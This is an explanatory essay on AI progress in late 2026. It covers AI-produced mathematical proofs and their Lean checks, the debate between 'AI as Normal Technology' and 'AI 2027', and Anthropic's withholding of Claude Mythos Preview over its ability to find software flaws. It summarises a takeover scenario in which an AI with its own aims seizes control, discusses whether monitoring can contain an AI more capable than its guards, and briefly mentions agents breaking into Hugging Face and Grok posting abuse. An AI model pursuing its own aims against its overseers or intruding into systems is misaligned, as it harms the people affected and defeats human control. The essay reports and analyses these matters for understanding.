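About 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Writing and checking a Lean version took another 17 hours. Scientific American wrote that the Lean check "all but guarantees" the proof is correct.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by the same model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, nearly always with a single prompt to a single agent, and reported solutions or progress on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these, or about 234, as fully solved. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had ruined the argument in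 one paper, and the other two depended on that paper.

None of those three papers came with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 did, but Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. For instance, one paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code always proved the main result, but someone who assumed so would have been wrong for about one in eight of these theorems.

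In November OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, or grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps for two *n*-by-*n* matrices, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes the AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. Doubling *n* therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that only repeated what experts believed would have been wrong. The result does not cover constant factors, so it may not speed up any real program.

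The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann proposed that all of the function's interesting zeros have a real part of 1/2. If so, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by roughly *x*<sup>1/2</sup> at most. One of OpenAI's October papers had already proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which gives a bound of roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. For *x* = 10<sup>24</sup>, the October bound is about 10<sup>21</sup>, a billion times larger than the bound of about 10<sup>12</sup> that would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

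Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. People announce proofs of it every year, and nearly all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge's was 17 million lines of Lean code with no paper, so volunteers could start testing it at once. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 files that compiled without errors and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A separately written kernel accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

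The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed all four of Xena's tests. The first test was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted before anyone had a proof to promote.

### Credit, cost and failed attempts

Lean can't show who had an idea first. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on a method for a problem closely related to Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, and has asked whether private material from Codex played a part. OpenAI denies having seen the work. It also says, in Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced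 its model.

Buckmaster also alleges that OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper acknowledging that its model had solved the problem, and that it wanted to leave out Alpöge, who works for a competitor. According to his account in Scientific American, when he threatened to go to the press, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own AI-assisted proof of a blow-up with no outside force, which Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The proof shows they were capable of such a result, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI knew in September.

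Even the phrase "AI proved it" can exaggerate AI's role. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting to the one that worked, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). By contrast, most of OpenAI's October papers needed one prompt.

On cost and failures, outsiders know only what the company tells them:

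| OpenAI release | Problems tried | Results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Not disclosed | 10 | Under $2,000 each |
| September 2026 | All open Millennium problems and a few others | Navier–Stokes | About $15 million for all attempts |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 | Solutions or progress on 372 | Very roughly $100–$1,000 each |

Willison calculated the $15 million by pricing 300 billion output tokens at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes took 130 billion of them, or about $6.5 million. Willison (2026) had complained in August that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release was better in this respect. If the failed attempts in that release cost as much as the successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 (about a month of a professor's salary) for each problem with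 a result.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs. An advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind every result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the group also wanted the companies to stop trying hard problems on private models, which risk creating "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

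Failed attempts matter much more when no proof checker is available. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 300, and writes convincing but wrong solutions to 5% of the other 3,700. Readers who can't tell right solutions from wrong ones will see 485 solutions, of which 185, or 38%, are wrong. If the model had solved 300 out of 400 with the same rate of convincing errors, they would see 305 solutions, and fewer than 2% would be wrong. So readers need to know how many problems the model tried to judge how far to trust any one solution. They don't need that number when a proof checker is available, because it rejects the wrong solutions.

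### Work without a proof checker

One reason to expect success to spread beyond mathematics is how the models learned it. OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and three former medallists graded them. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, its developers explain that they used general reinforcement learning methods, which they hoped would improve reasoning in other fields too. On the hardest problem, the model wrote that it had not found a solution. Lawyers and doctors would also find it useful for a model to indicate when it cannot solve a problem.

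However, reinforcement learning can only reward what someone or something can recognise as good. Experts can find and agree on the mistake in a wrong proof, but two good lawyers may disagree about a strategy even after the trial. The Decoder reported that some experts doubted how far the olympiad result would generalise. One of the model's developers told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with AGI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

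The Riemann proof supports the doubters in one respect. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that when Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it explains anything. Human experts did manage to unpack October's weaker result on the zeta function (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026), so at least some AI proofs can be made understandable. Outside mathematics, the doubters also have support from the expert reviewers who rejected AI papers on open-ended research and the Epoch staff who found the models' work below their standard.

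Some of the progress in mathematics seems likely to carry over to other fields, since the 2025 olympiad model learned to write good proofs without the proof checker Lean. But the rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath doesn't show how fast models will improve at law or management, where nobody can mark millions of practice answers cheaply and reliably.

That is only partly reassuring to people worried about catastrophe, because some dangerous work is easy to check. A hacker knows at once whether a break-in has worked, and an AI can practise on copies of real software as it practises on theorems. It is much harder to check whether a model has the aims its developers intended. A company could therefore build a model that is very good at breaking into computers well before it has a comparable test of whether the model is safe to release.

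## "AI as Normal Technology" against "AI 2027"

Even a model that can solve famous mathematical problems changes little outside mathematics until people find uses for it, and experts disagree about how long that takes. The dispute still centers on two works from April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI automates its own development, becomes superintelligent within three years and may then kill everyone. Governments have time to adapt if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, but only about a year left if events follow the *AI 2027* scenario.

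### Three stages with three speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through society. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the innovation, and people who make simple apps for themselves are the early adopters. A sudden improvement in the models speeds up invention, but developers still need time to improve the products, and people still need time to adapt to them.

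"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors were widespread but did little for productivity. The gains came once factory owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line, trained workers differently and gave them more autonomy.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect several things to slow AI in the same way, including safety concerns. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations make decisions using predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complicated models are harder to test. For example, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already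 prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis.

"AI as Normal Technology" also points to a gap between what a system can do on a good run (capability) and what it does every time (reliability). A program can learn chess in hours by playing itself, because losing does no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades, because developers had to make each round of driving safe before they could attempt a larger one. Regulators may hold back even a system that seems safer than people. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo's own analysis had found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

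None of this requires AI models to be weak. The essay attracted new readers after GPT-5 disappointed people, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned that anyone won over by the launch might have misunderstood the thesis. Someone can accept every mathematical result of autumn 2026 and still expect slow diffusion. The word "normal" makes this easy to miss, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, calls it the wrong word for a view that seems to expect something like AGI within a few decades.

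### Power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as a working concept, partly because nobody can rank minds on a single scale. They also think that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. The Ezra Klein Show's 2026 episode with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*, takes its title from this point. People today have almost the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare an AI system with people who use AI, and they doubt that the system would be much more capable.

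Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence expect very capable systems to gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining power, through methods that include audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", the security rule that a program gets access only to what it needs.

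Their policy is resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm wherever it comes from. They favour measures that help whether or not they are right about AI, such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and research on how criminals really use AI. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their argument has four steps:

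1. Restrictions leave only a few companies able to build the most capable models.
2. Many products then depend on the same models, so one flaw or theft affects all of them. Computer worms spread in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows.
3. Outside researchers and defenders lose access to the best tools.
4. If AI is a normal technology, its worst effects will be things like inequality and concentrated power, which the restrictions have made worse.

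This argument is strong against licences that protect the leading companies from competition, but weaker against a pause that binds those companies, because pausing the largest training runs doesn't take away any tool that people already have. Jotwell, a site where law professors review legal scholarship, points out that the argument also leaves room for laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

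### What they have revised

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy in 2026 but not their account of the dangers. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), separates two arguments that readers had often merged. Slow diffusion explains why jobs do not vanish overnight, but it does not protect against misuse, because attackers can start using a new model without waiting for an organization's approval. The amount of damage they do depends on whether they or the defenders gain more from the same tool.

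Kapoor and Narayanan cite older software as evidence that defenders can gain more than attackers. For years, programs that automatically hunt for security flaws have worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems and could fix what they found. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time in the early internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids now face real risk. They allow that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run, but think it would gain defenders a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind.

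"AI as Normal Technology" considers an intervention more "extraordinary" if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It warns that such measures could escalate. A government that really wanted to contain AI would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to private ones, then perhaps what researchers may publish. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and the paper argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but restricting them becomes less effective if developers can train very capable models with less and less computing power.

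In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, with Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation called STABL. In 2025 the two had treated recursive self-improvement as possible, but more likely to arrive gradually than in one jump. Kapoor and colleagues now take it seriously enough to want early warning of it. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, they want to know how to make clinical trials faster if AI speeds up drug discovery but trials remain slow.

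Narayanan, a leading critic of drastic measures, has gone further on regulation in a note about a chart of automation at Anthropic. He argues that people will keep doing work that nobody can specify precisely, which falls between tasks, and that this involvement keeps them in control. A closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without them, could end that. Narayanan calls such a loop "a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds". He can support governments regulating this kind of AI development without accepting the idea of superintelligence.

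### The chain in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI. Its scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain:

1. By March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, explained on a podcast from Lawfare that this means an AI as good as the best human coder, but much faster and cheaper.
2. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, and research speeds up fourfold.
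3. By September 2027 a successor can do the whole job of an AI researcher, including deciding what to try.
4. Around the end of the year, those automated researchers produce a superintelligence.

The story then has two endings. In one, OpenBrain races against China, and an AI with its own aims takes over and kills humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, returns to models that people can oversee and keeps control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

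Step 2 has its own bottleneck, because experiments still need computing power, so even that many fast coders speed up research only fourfold. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain from instant coding means that everything except coding had taken a quarter of the researchers' time. If it had taken half, research could at most have doubled in speed, and every later date would have slipped. Whether research speeds up that much can therefore be measured.

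The dates in *AI 2027* were always tentative. According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, Kokotajlo gave roughly a 50% chance that 2027 would end without even a superhuman coder. Each later step depends on the one before it, so the full sequence was even less likely. At the end of 2025, a new version of the forecasters' model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old version had. In spring 2026 they moved their dates earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

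### How the predictions have scored

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. It found that the progress it could measure had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predicted events had happened about on time. At 65% of the pace, the 23 months from the publication of "AI 2027" to its predicted superhuman coder would become about 35, moving the date from March 2027 to around March 2028. That calculation assumes a steady pace, but the best models have since improved faster than their earlier trend.

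Some individual predictions are now easy to check:

| Prediction in the scenario | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents at the bottom of the professional range | Mid-2025 | Doubtful |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster at the leading company | Early 2026 | Plausibly met during 2026 |
| A US defence contract for the leading company | Late 2026 | Met over a year early |
| Turmoil in the job market for junior programmers | Late 2026 | Partly met |
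| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed |

A programmer disputed the coding prediction in the comments on *AI 2027*, and one of its authors was inclined to agree that "amateur" would have been a fairer starting level. The entry on algorithmic progress rests on METR's estimate for Anthropic. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports that METR found two years' worth of progress at the previous pace in a single year, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The comparison is rough because METR was measuring benchmark scores, while the scenario refers to algorithms.

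The stock market prediction in "AI 2027" was clearly wrong. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose about 4%, from about 23,240 at the start of 2026 to 24,187 on 4 December. On this record, "AI 2027" was too early about several things but usually right about what would happen next, which is better than most AI forecasts have done.

### Does advanced AI spread slowly?

The AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of their claims, beginning with the claim that AI will diffuse slowly.

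It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Language models can spread like this because anyone who can write a message can use one, which was never true of older prediction software.

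These figures show that individuals adopt AI quickly, but they don't measure how often people use it or whether it helps. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project jokes that if AI spread this fast while slowing programmers down, as in METR's first trial, a tool that worked would spread even faster. That may be so, but the project is also conceding that people can widely adopt a tool before it helps them.

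The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument about who must adopt AI for its scenario to happen. The scenario requires adoption only by the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. Frontier companies use their own models at once, without waiting for regulatory approval or rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about arms races. Their argument is stronger for the economy as a whole, but slow diffusion in hospitals would do little to slow research inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

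### Are there speed limits?

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two decades that driverless cars took as evidence of a speed limit. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that AI took longer because it learns less from each example than people do, and that developers can improve this. It sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level.

One reader, who agreed with most of the reply, objected that a teenager learning to drive does not start from nothing. Evolution has already supplied balance, vision and reflexes, and the teenager may mostly need to learn to connect them to the controls. This weakens the example, though an AI could also build on abilities from earlier training.

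Better learning doesn't remove every delay. Doctors who want to know whether a drug prevents relapse within five years have to follow patients for five years, however capable the system that analyzes the results. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case where knowledge has to come from experiments on people and institutions, while the AI Futures Project has the stronger case in software and mathematics, where a computer can run the experiments.

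The two sides agree that AI research will become automated gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring, but the AI Futures Project points out that the face of Mount Everest is also continuous, and it is too steep to ski down safely. A quantity that doubles every six months grows without jumps, but after five years it is about 1,000 times as large. Gradual progress gives people time only if it is also slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor had no measurement in 2025 to show that it would be.

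### Is superintelligence a meaningful idea?

The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from a 2017 paper that "proves" no machine can be larger than a human, since size might mean height, weight or volume, and these can disagree. A jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The Project thinks intelligence works the same way: nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew. This settles the question of meaning in the Project's favour, because a concept can be vague in the middle and clear at the extremes. The vagueness therefore doesn't rule out a danger at the extremes.

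Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions about whether AI can get that far. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the limit in both, because so much of the outcome is chance. The AI Futures Project admits that forecasting is a well-chosen example, but asks why the limit should happen to be at the current human level, given that forecasters themselves had improved within a generation.

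Recent results cast some doubt on the forecasting prediction. AFP reported that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year before the spring 2026 round, the gap had been about 20 points. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if both groups have reached the limit. If the bots move well ahead over the next year or two, the prediction will have failed.

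### Can people control AI without aligning it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can make a model impossible to misuse, because the model often lacks the context. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The main defences therefore have to be outside the model, in spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls will help in the early stages, and its slowdown ending relies on them to gain time.

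It doubts that they would work against an AI more capable than the people guarding it. To explain why, it borrows a distinction from the computer scientist James Mickens, who joked that you are defending against either Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, or not-Mossad. A good password is enough against ordinary criminals but useless against Mossad, so intelligence agencies don't rely on computer security alone. They also try to ensure that their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

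Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about criminals who use AI, and the AI Futures Project has the stronger one about an AI that is itself the adversary. Which case matters more depends on how capable AI becomes. But present systems already cast some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that organisations will test an AI in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. In July 2025, after an update by Musk's xAI, the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours before xAI briefly withdrew it. Grok was not making important decisions, so Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it failed at the harmless stage, as they expect faulty systems to. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI's agents did real harm while still under development.

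### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. Their example of such a risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, so more observation would not remove it.

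"AI as Normal Technology" also objects to basing policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. It argues that a trustworthy probability requires either many similar past events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so the numbers are personal judgements and can differ by orders of magnitude. The estimates support this, ranging from the superforecasters' 0.38% to Redwood's roughly 20%. They cover different events and periods, but that explains only some of the gap.

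The AI Futures Project replies that the risk of nuclear war is hardly easier to estimate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has an exact model of that either. The AI Futures Project argues that deep uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist, and compares their reasoning to that of people who thought COVID-19 too uncertain to act on in early March 2020.

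Whether the disagreement matters depends on what a measure costs. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk a measure removes, *H* the harm and *C* the cost. The measure is worth taking when

p > C / (rH).

Suppose the harm is worth $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and two measures would each remove a tenth of the risk. A $10 billion reporting scheme would be worth its cost if the probability of harm were above 0.1%, as it is in every estimate above. A $2 trillion pause would be worth its cost only above 20%, and almost none of the estimates are that high. But someone who values humanity's survival at a hundred times the $100 trillion would support the pause at anything above 0.2%, so the choice depends on values as well as probabilities.

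So unreliable probabilities are a serious objection only to precautions that require large sacrifices. Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that the sign of *r* is uncertain. If restricting AI leaves society less able to defend itself, a pause could add to the risk, and then no probability would justify it. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people reject. The AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals on bias and discrimination would pass that test, and they might not.

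On the sixth point, whether to prepare for distant dangers, the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in planning for what follows advanced AI, which they compare to planning for electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project answers that people now regret not having acted decades ago on antibiotic resistance or housing. The project is right that a danger being far off is no reason to do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor already support many of the measures it wants, including transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, and it calls them "maybe 75% allies".

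### Users, jobs and revenue

Each side can find support in how AI has been adopted since 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven, and ChatGPT had just over 800 million a year earlier. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million, according to PPC Land. Few products have spread so fast. But Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people are taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Both can be true, since user counts measure how many people use a tool and Vinsel is describing how they fit it into their lives.

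Employment has changed much less. Derek Thompson observed in 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate. A 2025 study of 25,000 Danish workers by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and average time savings of about 3%. Young workers may be an exception. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used American payroll records to show in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. This decline fits the scenario's prediction about junior programmers, though higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of it.

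Narayanan treats software engineering as the best preview of how AI will affect other jobs. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but companies still need engineers, and it is unclear whether the people who use the software have benefited. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that nothing stops AI from learning the remaining work too, including managing other AIs, because companies can pay people to record themselves doing it. That may eventually prove right, but so far Chen and Stratton have found that firms wrote more code without finishing many more projects, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

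The Remote Labor Index tests whole jobs more directly. The company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety gave agents 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a product or animating a video, and asked whether a client would accept the result. At the index's launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The models tested are now more than a year old, so this result is weak evidence about the agents of December 2026. It did show that agents could do well on benchmarks while failing at nearly all of the paid work they were given.

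Companies' demonstrations of AI doing longer tasks need checking too. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues noted that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long, that student operating systems are easy to find online, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. The claim was hype in the sense of exaggeration, but the advance was real, and Rabanser and his colleagues still counted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

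Revenue is harder to inflate than a demonstration, because customers have to pay. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. That is about $25 a year for each of its 800 million weekly users. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 2026. The two companies' latest figures total about $50 billion, less than 0.2% of American economic output, which supports "AI as Normal Technology". But few large companies have ever tripled their sales in a year or less, and that growth supports "AI 2027".

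### The fall in AI shares

Investors became less optimistic in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. People who think AI is hype could take these losses as confirmation.

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect and how heavily they discount profits that lie in the future. If profits grow at a steady rate *g* and investors want a return of *k*, a share that earns *D* next year is worth

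P = D / (k − g).

With growth of 5% and a required return of 8%, the share is worth about 33 times next year's profit. If investors become nervous and want 8.4%, it is worth about 29 times, a fall of 12%. That is as large as the whole fall in the Nasdaq, with no change in the company's products or expected profits.

Reuters gave financial reasons of this kind for the November sell-off. Investors worried about how companies would pay for data centres, whether the spending would earn a return, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. None of these worries is evidence about what models can do. Four days after the worst of the sell-off, Anthropic released a model that set a new record on Epoch's capability index. Competition can also lower profits while capability rises, because customers keep the gains if several companies sell equally good models.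 After March 2000 the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value in under three years, while the number of internet users kept growing.

The fall does count against financial claims, because it suggests that investors had overestimated how much profit AI companies would make, or how soon. They had not given up on the industry, though. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic was still aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public later that month. A longer slump could also slow AI development, because frontier companies pay for chips and data centres with investors' money. That would achieve some of what supporters of a pause want, but without the safety work that a pause is meant to allow.

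## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld as too dangerous

A company can back up a warning about a model by refusing to release it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT that could continue a prompt with several plausible paragraphs. Fearing that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might not be the right one. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping its model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. Yann LeCun asked whether people should stop having babies, since any new human might also spread fake news.

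OpenAI exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. It released larger versions in May and August 2019, and two graduate students at Brown University used about $50,000 worth of computing to make their own copy of the full model, which they published. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public, so releasing the full model added little danger. Machine-written spam became a nuisance only years later, with much better models.

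One of GPT-2's authors was Dario Amodei, whose own company withheld a model in April 2026.

### What Anthropic announced

The new model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that only the most skilled people were still better than AI models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

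Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it to search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also searched open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) and reported the flaws it found to the people who maintain each program. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

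Outsiders could check very little of this at first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of many findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a tiny change to the document produces a completely different code. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company wrote the finding before publishing the hash. The hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious.

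Some experts suspected marketing. An expert quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* said the news "smells overhyped", because Anthropic was praising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Marcus added that AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, wondered whether the project was an "overhyped marketing campaign" and began counting its results. The independent developer Simon Willison, however, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about the model, later put himself at "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

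A company gives up sales when it withholds a finished model. Withholding Claude Mythos Preview is therefore somewhat better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than a speech about danger would be, unless the company lacked the computing power to serve the model widely anyway. Its claim that the model was too dangerous to release needed testing whether or not the company was sincere.

### Finding, exploiting and fixing

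Anthropic's announcement mixed together three abilities that are easy to confuse. Finding a flaw means noticing a weakness in a program. Exploiting it means working out how to use that weakness to do something forbidden, such as taking control of the machine. Fixing it means changing the program to remove the weakness without breaking anything else. Someone with one of these abilities may lack the others.

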